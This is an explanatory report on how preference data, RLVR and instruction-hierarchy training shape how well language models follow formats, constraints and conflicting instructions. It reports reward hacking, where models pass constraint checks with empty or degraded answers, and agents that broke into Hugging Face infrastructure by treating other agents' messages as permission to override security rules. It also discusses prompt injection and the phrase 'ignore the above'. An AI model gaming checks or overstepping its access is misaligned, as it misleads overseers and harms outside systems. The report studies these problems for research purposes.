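The best evidence on format comes from preference data, the paired responses that DPO trains on. Developers often use such pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores responses during later training. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed the examples that contained lists or bold type from a set of about 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs in which the responses differed only in that the preferred one used a list.

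Without the extra pairs, the reward model chose the list version 51% of the time, close to chance. Adding about 100 pairs, or 0.14% of the total, raised that to 71.5%, and about 500 raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, 500 pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

The researchers next used four of these reward models to train Llama-3-8B with DPO. The model already used a lot of lists and bold type, and it used more after training with any of the four, even the one whose training data had no added bias. So cleaning the preference data doesn't undo a habit the model already has.

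The choice of labeller for the pairs can also introduce a habit. When GPT-4 Turbo compared responses that differed only in their emojis, it chose the version with emojis 87% of the time. Human preference data did not show this bias. A developer who used GPT-4 Turbo to save money on human labellers could have trained a model to use more emojis than its users wanted. Judge models have changed since 2024, so their biases may be different now.

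These experiments measure what a model does by default, when the prompt doesn't mention format, and don't test whether it stops using lists when asked. A model can have a strong default and still follow format instructions well if its training data also contain requests for other formats.

### Asking models to break their habits

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests instructions that conflict with common habits. The researchers reviewed widely used supervised fine-tuning datasets, listed the conventions that annotators follow, and reversed those conventions. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and judge models score the answers. After some tuning, the judges agreed with human-verified scores 98% of the time.

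These are the English scores of four models from 2025, rounded to whole numbers. The two Qwen columns show versions of Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly (Instruct) and one that reasons first (Thinking).

| Type | What the model faces | o3 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice question with no correct option | 57 | 52 | 35 | 6 |
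| Intentional flaws | A request for a set number of typos in each sentence | 88 | 45 | 36 | 57 |
| Code without comments | A request for working code and no comments | 83 | 83 | 85 | 80 |
| Unusual formatting | Ten pieces of advice with no list and no paragraph breaks | 68 | 45 | 22 | 58 |
| Deliberate errors | Ten easy questions, of which exactly five answers must be right | 79 | 31 | 22 | 58 |
| Instructional induction | A familiar kind of problem that invites a stock solution | 71 | 52 | 47 | 40 |
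| Mid-turn modification | Instructions that change partway through | 85 | 56 | 59 | 65 |
| Counterfactual answering | Counterfactual questions with explicit constraints | 82 | 64 | 52 | 69 |
| Overall | | 76 | 50 | 40 | 54 |

Qwen3 Instruct ranked fifth among the 15 models compared on the original IFEval, but fifteenth on this benchmark. One of the two Qwen versions scores 22 on unusual formatting and the other 58. They have the same size and architecture, so the difference must come from the reasoning, the different post-training, or both.

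The overall score is only a rough measure of adherence because the question-correction items contain no directive. One example asks how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other 40, and offers four answers from 1,516 to 1,519. The correct answer is 1,520, so the model should point out that none of the options is right. Qwen3 Thinking's score of 6 shows that it usually failed to do so, which is a different fault from ignoring an instruction.

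Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute the failures to "cognitive inertia" from SFT, which is plausible, but they didn't retrain any model to test it. Their code results complicate the explanation. They say annotators favour well-commented code as well as neat lists, yet Qwen3 Instruct left out comments 85% of the time and managed unusual formatting only 22% of the time. Perhaps the model saw code both with and without comments in training, but rarely saw ten tips in one unbroken paragraph. If so, the failures are due more to a lack of examples that depart from the habit than to the strength of the habit.

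### Tone and persona

A *persona* instruction, such as "answer as a cardiologist", affects the whole response, including its vocabulary and level of detail. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also affects how well a model follows other instructions. They took role-play requests from real chat logs and wrote two versions of each that differed only in the role phrase. In one pair, both prompts call for Python code to detect sepsis, exactly eight sentences and a fixed closing phrase, but only one includes "as a data scientist".

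Every prompt had one to three constraints of the IFEval type. The researchers compared over 1,300 pairs per model, and these are the per-prompt strict scores:

| Model | Without persona | With persona | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | −30.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | −28.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | −27.0 |
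| Qwen3.5 35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | −27.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | −20.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | −24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −17.0 |

These losses are large for a few added words, and they also occurred in larger Qwen models. Adding the persona also moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from last place to fourth and shrank the gap between the best and worst models from over 14 points to under 8.

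Adherence fell most for constraints on the body of the text: required and forbidden words, word counts and fixed closing phrases. It fell less for titles and section labels. Ji and colleagues think the persona encourages detailed, expert content, which competes with these constraints. Responses with a persona were longer, but adjusting for length hardly changed the estimated effect on adherence.

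Most of the models fit this explanation. The Qwen models gained 18 to 20 points on a judge's rating of expert depth and lost a lot of adherence, while Claude gained no depth and lost the least adherence. Llama doesn't fit. It gained only one point of depth but lost the most adherence, so something other than expert content must have displaced its constraints.

The study varied prompts, not training data, so it can't show where the conflict comes from. One possibility is that role-play examples in fine-tuning data seldom include word limits or banned words. A model could then learn to play a role and to meet constraints without being trained on both together. To test this, a developer could fine-tune the same base model twice and include examples that combine the two in only one run.

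### A few good examples or many

Developers disagree about how much data it takes to train a model this way. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues reported that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower. Their *superficial alignment hypothesis* is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people, so a small set of excellent examples should be enough.

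An experiment published in April 2026 points the other way, at least for exact constraints. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* describes fine-tuning two models on two instruction datasets, using either all the examples or a tenth of them. Five selection methods each chose a different tenth. These are the IFEval scores:

| Model and dataset | All examples | Best tenth | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
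| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | about 53 | 52.1 | 49.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 50.9 | 48.5 | 47.8 |

Models trained on the full data did better in all four comparisons, but models trained on the selected subsets did better on most other tests. When a judge model compared whole responses, models trained on the paper's own selection won more often than they lost against models trained on all the data. The difference between wins and losses was 17% to 31% of the prompts. A developer who evaluates data with a judge model could therefore discard nine tenths of it, see an improvement, and not notice that the model had become worse at following word limits.

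The paper's results don't quite support its conclusion that scale matters more than quality for instruction following. With Llama and Alpaca-GPT4, the best and worst tenths of the data differ by over eight points despite being the same size, and the best tenth trails the full dataset by less than seven. The choice of dataset mattered even more. For both models, every tenth of WizardLM beat the whole of Alpaca-GPT4. WizardLM contains simple prompts rewritten into harder tasks with several steps, so it probably has more explicit requirements per example. The content of the examples seems to matter at least as much as their number. The IFEval comparison also lacks a randomly chosen tenth, which would separate the effect of having less data from that of selecting for something other than constraints.

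Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis have meanwhile made it more precise. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that has access to θ and scores at least δ on T.

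The program may contain compressed training examples, a small set of extra weights, or just a prompt. The hypothesis is now that a short program with access to a pretrained model can score high on many hard tasks. "Short" and "high" have no fixed thresholds, and the measured lengths are only upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist.

On IFEval, the three pretrained models in the study reached their best scores with programs of roughly 10 to 25 million bits, or one to three megabytes, a tiny amount compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. Olmo 3 7B reached 68.5% this way, while the same network with random weights never got above 26.6%. After ordinary post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, little more than a kilobyte, brought hardly any further gain. But the post-training data for these models included training data for IFEval, so part of this result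 may come from practice on the kinds of constraint IFEval tests.

The revised hypothesis is compatible with the April result because it concerns how much information a model needs to reach a particular score, and scores can still rise as a developer adds data. Critics had shown that scores do keep rising on many tasks, which is partly why Vergara-Browne and colleagues built the target score into their definition. However, developers can no longer use the hypothesis to decide when to stop collecting examples. It does suggest why models with similar pretraining can differ so much in adherence. Both may be able to write formally, but one may need far more fine-tuning to do so on request.

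### Data for a tone decorator

Heris did not train any models on decorators, but these experiments suggest what training data would make a model follow "+++Tone(style=formal)" reliably. Most importantly, the same task should appear with a formal style, with a casual style and with no decorator, and the responses should differ in tone while their content stays much the same. If the decorator appeared only with "formal", the model could fit the data by always writing formally.

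The examples should also combine the decorator with other directives, such as word limits and required keywords, since the persona results suggest that a model doesn't automatically follow both. Tasks should vary in subject and length and include some where formality is unusual, such as writing a joke. The mix should also include plain requests like "keep it formal", to tie the new notation to wording the model can already follow. The model can presumably already write formal prose, so it may not need many examples, but the existing experiments don't establish how many.

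Heris warns that a fine-tuned model may overfit to the decorator pattern. It would then respond to the exact string instead of its meaning, and a few variations would expose this:

| Prompt | A model that learned the directive | A model that overfitted to the string |
|---|---|---|
| +++Tone(style=formal) | Formal | Formal |
| +++Tone( style = "formal" ) | Formal | Its usual tone |
| "Please keep this formal" | Formal | Its usual tone |
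| +++Tone(style=casual) | Casual | Formal |
| "Explain what +++Tone(style=formal) means" | Its usual tone | Formal |

The two models behave identically on the first prompt, so both would get full marks on a test that uses only the training syntax. Such a test could miss failures like the one Lyu and colleagues found, where one model's accuracy fell by more than half when they changed the wording around maths problems after fine-tuning.

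Such a test would need careful scoring, because formality is hard to judge. Ji and colleagues had three people rate whether responses used a suitable register, and these ratings correlated only weakly to moderately (0.37 to 0.48) with the judge model's. Comparing two responses to the same task, one with the decorator and one without, would probably work better than grading each alone.

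## How training with rewards changes adherence to exact and conflicting instructions

A program can check in milliseconds whether a reply has the right word count or is valid JSON, while formality is hard to score. Developers don't need to write example answers for constraints that a program can check, because the model can generate its own answers and training can reward the ones that pass.

### From preference pairs to programmed checks

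Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. If the preferred response is now 1.5 times as probable as it was for the copy, and the rejected response is half as probable, the ratio of these two changes is 3, and training pushes it higher. A pair can teach the model to follow the JSON instruction if the preferred response is valid JSON and the rejected one isn't, but someone has to find a valid response first.

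*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) needs only prompts and a checking program. In its most common form, GRPO, each training step works like this:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. The program checks each one and gives it a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The software turns each reward r into an *advantage*: A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
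4. Training raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to the Rome prompt and two are valid JSON. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each fail gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one response had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. If all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt, so RLVR can't teach a constraint that the model never satisfies by chance.

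Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped the response pass. Over many groups, the effects of irrelevant choices mostly cancel out. But training reinforces anything that regularly accompanies passing, including short, empty answers that leave little room for mistakes.

### Training on new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, also tested ways to train models for it. They took requests from a public fine-tuning dataset and added constraints from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench. They used a list of known conflicts to avoid combining contradictory constraints. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts with 16 responses each, and a typical run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

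They trained Tülu 3 8B, an Ai2 model that had already been through DPO. These are its scores in per cent, overall and for some of the constraint categories:

| | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, overall | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFEval, keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| IFEval, length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| IFBench, overall | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench, format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
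| IFBench, words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

A day of extra training raised a model's IFBench score by 19 points without changing its architecture. That gain is as large as the gaps between leading companies' models.

Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better scores than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. One possible reason is that the reward adds up the constraints satisfied. With five constraints, the responses in a group will rarely all earn the same reward, so more prompts contribute to training.

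The researchers also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts. To make the DPO pairs, they collected responses from five models, but these satisfied every constraint on only 6% to 26% of the prompts. Of the prompts that models got completely right, 54% had a single constraint and 2% had five, so the pairs mostly taught easy cases. These are the strict scores:

| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
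|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO scores nine or ten points higher on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data. On IFBench its lead is 3.4 and 1.3 points, or about ten and four prompts out of 300. The main run started from the same DPO model and reached 44.6 on IFBench, so setup or scoring details seem to matter more for unfamiliar constraints than the choice between the two methods.

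Another run started from Llama 3.1 8B, the base model underneath Tülu, and used a chat template that made the model reason before answering. It scored 88.2 on the familiar constraints in IFEval, four points below the trained Tülu model, and 54.1 on the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench, almost ten points above it. Both models have the same architecture and pretraining. The Llama run also allowed much longer outputs and had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

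### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

Several of the experiments show that what a model learns depends closely on its training examples. In one, Pyatkin and colleagues trained on the 29 new constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of the IFEval types. IFEval scores were highest when all 25 were included, while IFBench scores hardly changed. Training on the IFEval constraints evidently teaches a model little beyond those constraints.

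The model's performance also depends on the numbers in a constraint. When the training prompts set maximum lengths of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts set maximums of 1 to 20, the model did worse than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

The researchers also left whole categories of constraints out of training. IFEval scores fell most without the length or keyword constraints and barely changed without those on letter case or detectable format. The format result is weak evidence that training on some categories generalises to others, because the starting model already passed 94.2% of the format constraints and had little left to learn. The letter case result is somewhat better evidence, since the model initially passed 82.9% of those constraints.

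The format of the training conversations also matters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on IFBench's single prompts after training on ordinary single prompts, but 34.7 after training on conversations in which the user asks the model to rewrite an earlier answer to fit a constraint. Training on a mixture of both gave 54.8.

Ai2's scores for a larger model, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, follow the two benchmarks through a complete post-training process:

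| Stage | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.7 | 29.7 |
| DPO | 87.3 | 36.3 |
| RLVR | 88.8 | 39.7 |

Over the DPO and RLVR stages, adherence scores barely changed on IFEval but rose by ten points on IFBench. IFBench has about 300 prompts, so chance could explain the 3.4-point gain during RLVR, but probably not the whole rise. Even if the RLVR gain is real, it may not come from the constraint checks, because that stage also included other kinds of task.

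The finished model still scores 49 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval. The experiment with 5 to 25 IFEval types suggests that memorised constraint types explain part of that gap. But IFBench is also harder, since any writer would find it more difficult to avoid two consecutive words with the same first letter than to avoid commas. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the effect of memorisation.

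A newer way of making preference pairs gives mixed evidence. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) alters one constraint in a prompt so that the set of valid responses grows, partly overlaps with the old set, or shares nothing with it. For example, changing "at least 400 words" to "at least 300 words" makes the set grow. The paper then pairs responses so that a correct response to the first prompt can be wrong for the second. The model can reduce its loss only by distinguishing between the prompts, as with the formal and casual examples in supervised fine-tuning.

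They trained two models with DPO on pairs built from 433 of the IFEval prompts and tested them on the other 108. The scores are the percentage of prompts on which a model satisfied every constraint:

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.2 | 90.7 | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6 | 88.0 | 22.5 | 36.4 |

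Qwen's results fit the memorisation account, with a gain of 19.5 points on familiar constraints but only 5.5 on unfamiliar ones. Llama's results point the other way, since its IFBench score rose by almost 14 points without any training on IFBench-style prompts. Training on IFBench's own training prompts instead gave a slightly lower score of 34.4. AutoIF, an older method of making checked pairs, brought Llama to 35.7, so the new pairing scheme explains little of this gain. The same training data can thus improve one model's instruction following in general but help another mostly on familiar constraints.

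### Passing the check without answering the question

A program that counts keywords doesn't measure the quality of the response. In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt was a maths problem about a flower shop's prices, with constraints on length, keywords and highlighted text. An overtrained model repeated the required keywords in bold and didn't attempt the maths.

This is *reward hacking*, in which the model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The damage is usually milder. After RLVR, Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on school maths and general knowledge fell by only one or two points. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, also rated the starting model's answers to the underlying requests as better than the trained model's.

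The researchers also tried adding a general reward model, which scored any response that satisfied at least one constraint. A high score raised the training reward by 1, and a low score reduced it by 0.5. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but IFEval ended at 86.1 and IFBench at 30. The researchers describe the loss of instruction following as slight, but on IFBench it was over three quarters of the gain, although this run was also shorter, at 1,100 steps.

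*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in current models. Three strong judge models rated, from 1 to 10, how well each IFBench response answered the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request when the prompt contained nothing else. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check for five numbers but scored 2.00.

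Among the frontier models tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to give lower-quality answers, and those with the highest scores lost the most quality when a constraint was added. IFBench rankings, such as the one from Artificial Analysis, measure only whether a model meets the constraints. Some of the large gaps between companies may therefore reflect how readily their models sacrifice answer quality to meet a constraint, and a user who wants both quality and compliance would rank the models differently.

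Comparing models from different companies can't show that RLVR causes this, but Ai2 releases its models at each stage of training, so they can be compared before and after RLVR. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the RLVR version satisfied more constraints than the DPO version but gave worse answers.

Their remedy, CALIF, uses the starting model's own probabilities as a rough test of whether a response still answers the request. Before training, the starting model writes one response to each prompt with the constraints and one without them. The software then computes how probable each response would be, per token, if the prompt had contained only the request. These two values set a lower and an upper limit for the training run:

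- Below the lower limit, a response gets the ordinary reward for its constraints.
- Between the limits, it gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint.
- Above the upper limit, it gets nothing.

The upper limit on probability discourages repetition. Repeated phrases are very easy to predict, so a model rewarded for probability alone soon starts repeating itself.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. These are the average results on IFBench:

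| | Constraints satisfied (%) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF achieved about 43% of ordinary RLVR's gain in meeting constraints, without the loss in quality. On prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with ordinary RLVR and by 0.28 with CALIF. So a good part of what ordinary RLVR teaches, at least in models this small, seems to be to write bad answers that meet the constraints.

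Ordinary RLVR also weakened adherence to instructions that no program can check. On three benchmarks in which judges apply written criteria, it beat the starting model in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF did so in 40. On one of these benchmarks, the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning fully satisfied 18.1% of prompts before training, 12.4% after ordinary RLVR and 19.3% after CALIF. Training a model heavily on word counts and keywords could therefore make it worse at following instructions such as "write for a ten-year-old".

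### When instructions conflict

A single response could satisfy all the instructions discussed so far. But if the operator's system prompt contains +++Tone(style=formal) and the user writes "be casual", the model has to choose whose instruction to follow, and skill at writing in either tone doesn't help it choose.

The standard approach goes back to a 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, which ranked instructions by source in an *instruction hierarchy*. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), they trained models on artificial conflicts so that higher-priority instructions would override lower-priority ones. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that this framing covers several security problems. In a prompt injection, for example, a web page or file contains text written to look like an instruction, which a model with a working hierarchy should ignore.

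Ignoring the hierarchy can have serious consequences. During evaluations in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure to look for information that might help with their tasks. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026), some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

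In 2025, the role labels in a chat template didn't reliably settle conflicts between instructions. That year's IHEval benchmark ranked system messages first, then user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports that models' performance dropped sharply when these sources disagreed, and that stating the ranking in the prompt barely helped.

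Other tests examine whether the content of an instruction outweighs its system or user label. Suppose the system prompt asks for capitals and the user asks for lower case. A model that writes in capitals may be following the system prompt, or it may just tend to produce capitals. Swapping the two instructions separates these explanations, because only a model that follows the label will switch to lower case. If a benchmark tests each conflict in only one arrangement, a model can get a perfect score through a preference unrelated to priority.

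Developers have since tried several ways of getting models to act on the label. One is a small architectural change that adds a learned vector to every token to mark it as system, user or data. In most models, only the markers around a message carry that information. Another trains the model to reason about which instruction has priority before it answers. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trained the model to resolve the conflicts correctly. The other half stayed compatible, so the model couldn't earn its rewards by ignoring every user.

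### Training on artificial conflicts

Chen and colleagues divide a task into *goals*, or what to accomplish, and *constraints*, or limits on how to do it. "Summarise this paper" is a goal, and "in exactly three bullets" is a constraint. Recent training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA included examples where two constraints conflict and where a constraint conflicts with a goal, but none where two goals conflict.

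To fill the gap, the researchers wrote pairs of text-processing instructions that operate on each other. In one example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right response wraps the user's sentence in tags without obeying it. Python code can carry out both instructions, so the researchers got 9,544 right answers and 9,544 wrong ones without human labellers. They then trained two models on these answers with DPO.

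They tested the models on four existing benchmarks of conflicts, covering format rules, competing tasks, safety rules and injected instructions in tool results. Their measure is the *conflict resistance rate*, which is performance with a conflict divided by performance without one. A model that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when another message interferes has a rate of 75%. The table shows the average change in percentage points:

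| Comparison | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, then trained on goal conflicts | +34.3 | +19.4 |
| Trained on NVIDIA's conflicts, then with goal conflicts added to the mix | +18.0 | +10.5 |

Scores on tasks without conflicts changed little on average, by between −1.1 and +1.7 points.

Training on requests that users wouldn't normally make, such as swapping the case of the system prompt, made the models better at refusing injected instructions in tool outputs. The second row is weaker evidence for this kind of conflict because the combined training set had 15,850 pairs and NVIDIA's subset had 6,306, so some of the improvement may come from more data. The researchers also did not test attacks designed to defeat the trained models, which an attacker would try.

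### OpenAI's Model Spec on instructions

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should treat instructions. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), neither developers nor users can override its hard rules, which mostly concern safety and the law. Everything else is a default. Users and developers can change some defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, only with an explicit instruction, while others, such as tone and style, can also adapt to the context.

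OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it aims for models to go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand the intentions behind them. Constantin (2026) describes this in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* as understanding what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

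That summary goes a little too far. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new versions of the Spec and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Under the new version, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. It criticises both purely literal compliance and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, should seek clarification when needed. It may warn a user about a bad idea but should leave the decision to the user.

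The update removed most of the detailed style rules, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. This gives a model more to infer, but according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If an operator's prompt requires a formal tone, the model should keep it even when a user writes casually. Even an explicit request from the user to be casual would rank below the operator's instruction.

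The Spec also conflicts with how IFBench scores responses. When a prompt asks for exactly five numbers, IFBench gives a full score to "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which meets the requirement but ignores the intent of the request. A model that asked the user what the numbers were for would probably fail.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes. One reason it gave in March is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

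### Is priority a rule or a pattern?

A model could resolve every conflict in its training data correctly by learning the general rule that the higher-ranked message wins. It could also do so by learning to ignore anything that resembles the losing instructions in that data, such as "ignore the above".

The results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned something close to a rule. In training, the same instruction wins when it is in the system message and loses when it comes from the user, so the model has to decide by role because the content doesn't show which instruction to follow. The training contained only English text-processing tasks with conflicts between system and user messages. The benchmarks include tool outputs, safety rules and six languages, and the first comparison in the table showed gains in all ten categories tested. A memorised list of suspicious phrases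 would be unlikely to transfer that far.

But the models may not have learned the intended rule. In every training example, the right response treats the user's message as text to process, never as a request to carry out. The rule "Treat the lower message as data" would fit all 9,544 examples, but it would be a bad rule for a chatbot, whose users mostly send legitimate requests. The stable scores on tasks without conflicts show that the models didn't fully adopt this rule, but there are traces of it. In a few cases, the conflict resistance rate exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one, which the researchers count as excessive caution. They recommend adding training examples without conflicts.

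Adding a new type of conflict to the training data improved results, which is also evidence that the models had not learned a fully general rule. If training on NVIDIA's conflicts had already taught them to follow the higher-ranked instruction, adding the goal conflicts should have helped little, however many examples there were. Adherence to exact constraints has improved in a similar way, with each new variety of training prompt raising results on tests where they had lagged after earlier training. Training on priority seems to transfer more widely than training on word counts, perhaps because priority is one relation between messages, while counting sentences and avoiding repeated letters are separate skills.

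A sharper test would remove the role labels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) puts all the conflicting instructions in a single message, so the chat template can't indicate which has priority. Instead, it gives each instruction a number and tells the model to use the numbers to resolve conflicts. In one example, a developer's configuration has 82, a skill file 61 and the user's message 40. If swapping the numbers changes which instruction the model follows, the model is applying the rule in the prompt. If it follows the developer's text either way, it is relying on what developers' instructions usually look like.

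Until models pass tests like that, which instructions take priority depends partly on the template. Training a model to obey the system turn doesn't help an operator if the template, like Gemma 3's, has no system turn.

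## Why instructions about reasoning are followed less than instructions about answers

A reasoning model writes a trace and then an answer, and a user can give instructions about either one. Models follow instructions about the trace, such as "Keep your reasoning under 80 words", far less often than instructions about the answer, such as "Reply in JSON", unless the developer has trained the model to respond to a specific switch for controlling the trace. The trace can also change how well the model follows instructions about the answer, because the model writes it after reading those instructions and before carrying them out.

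### Switches that developers train

Users of Alibaba's Qwen3 models can type "/no_think" to get an answer without a trace, or "/think" to get one with a trace. These strings are ordinary text, much like "+++Reasoning", but Alibaba trained the models on them. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the process. After two stages of training on long reasoning, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of two kinds of example:

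- In thinking examples, the prompt contains "/think" or no flag at all, and the response contains a full trace. The examples without a flag make thinking the default.
- In non-thinking examples, the prompt contains "/no_think", and the response has an empty thinking block followed by the answer.

Some training examples were longer conversations with several flags inserted at random, and the response always obeyed the latest one. A model needs examples like these, where the response changes with the directive, to learn to follow it. A final stage of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task and, among other things, rewarded the model for switching correctly.

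The team tested the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage. Its in-house tests included ThinkFollow, which checks whether the model obeys flags scattered through a conversation, and LengthCtrl, which checks whether it can do creative writing to a target length.

| Test | Mode | After reasoning training | After training on the flags | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
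| ThinkFollow | Both | – | 88.7 | 98.9 |
| IFEval, per prompt, strict | Thinking | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| IFEval, per prompt, strict | Non-thinking | – | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| LengthCtrl | Thinking | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| LengthCtrl | Non-thinking | – | 84.9 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Thinking | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |

So a model can learn to follow an instruction about its reasoning almost perfectly. But ThinkFollow uses the same flags as the training data, so the score is weak evidence that the model would follow other wordings, such as "please don't overthink this".

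An empty thinking block also doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) compared Qwen3-8B in no-think mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode, on AIME 2024. Qwen3-8B wrote 4,062 tokens on average, and the older model wrote 1,729. Qwen3-8B also wrote "wait" 646 times, a word typical of traces in which a model corrects itself. Some of the reasoning had apparently moved into the answer, so switching thinking off may not produce short answers.

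*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) attributes this leakage partly to architecture, because both modes use the same feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately). A version that separates the modes wrote shorter no-think answers with much less leaked reasoning. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) examines the same problem in six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and models from OpenAI and Google.

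Training also gives the "off" setting an effect that an empty reasoning block alone doesn't have. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared two ways of getting an immediate answer from models that accept images and video: the model's official non-thinking setting, and the thinking prompt with an empty trace already filled in. Neither produces any reasoning, and the prompts differ by only a line or a flag. Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with the empty trace. These models seem to have learned to answer without a trace only when the prompt uses the non-thinking setting.

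### Effort levels

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have three levels of reasoning instead of an on-off switch. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the models to respond to a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt. A higher level makes the average trace longer and usually makes the answers more accurate. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.4% of the AIME 2025 problems at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high.

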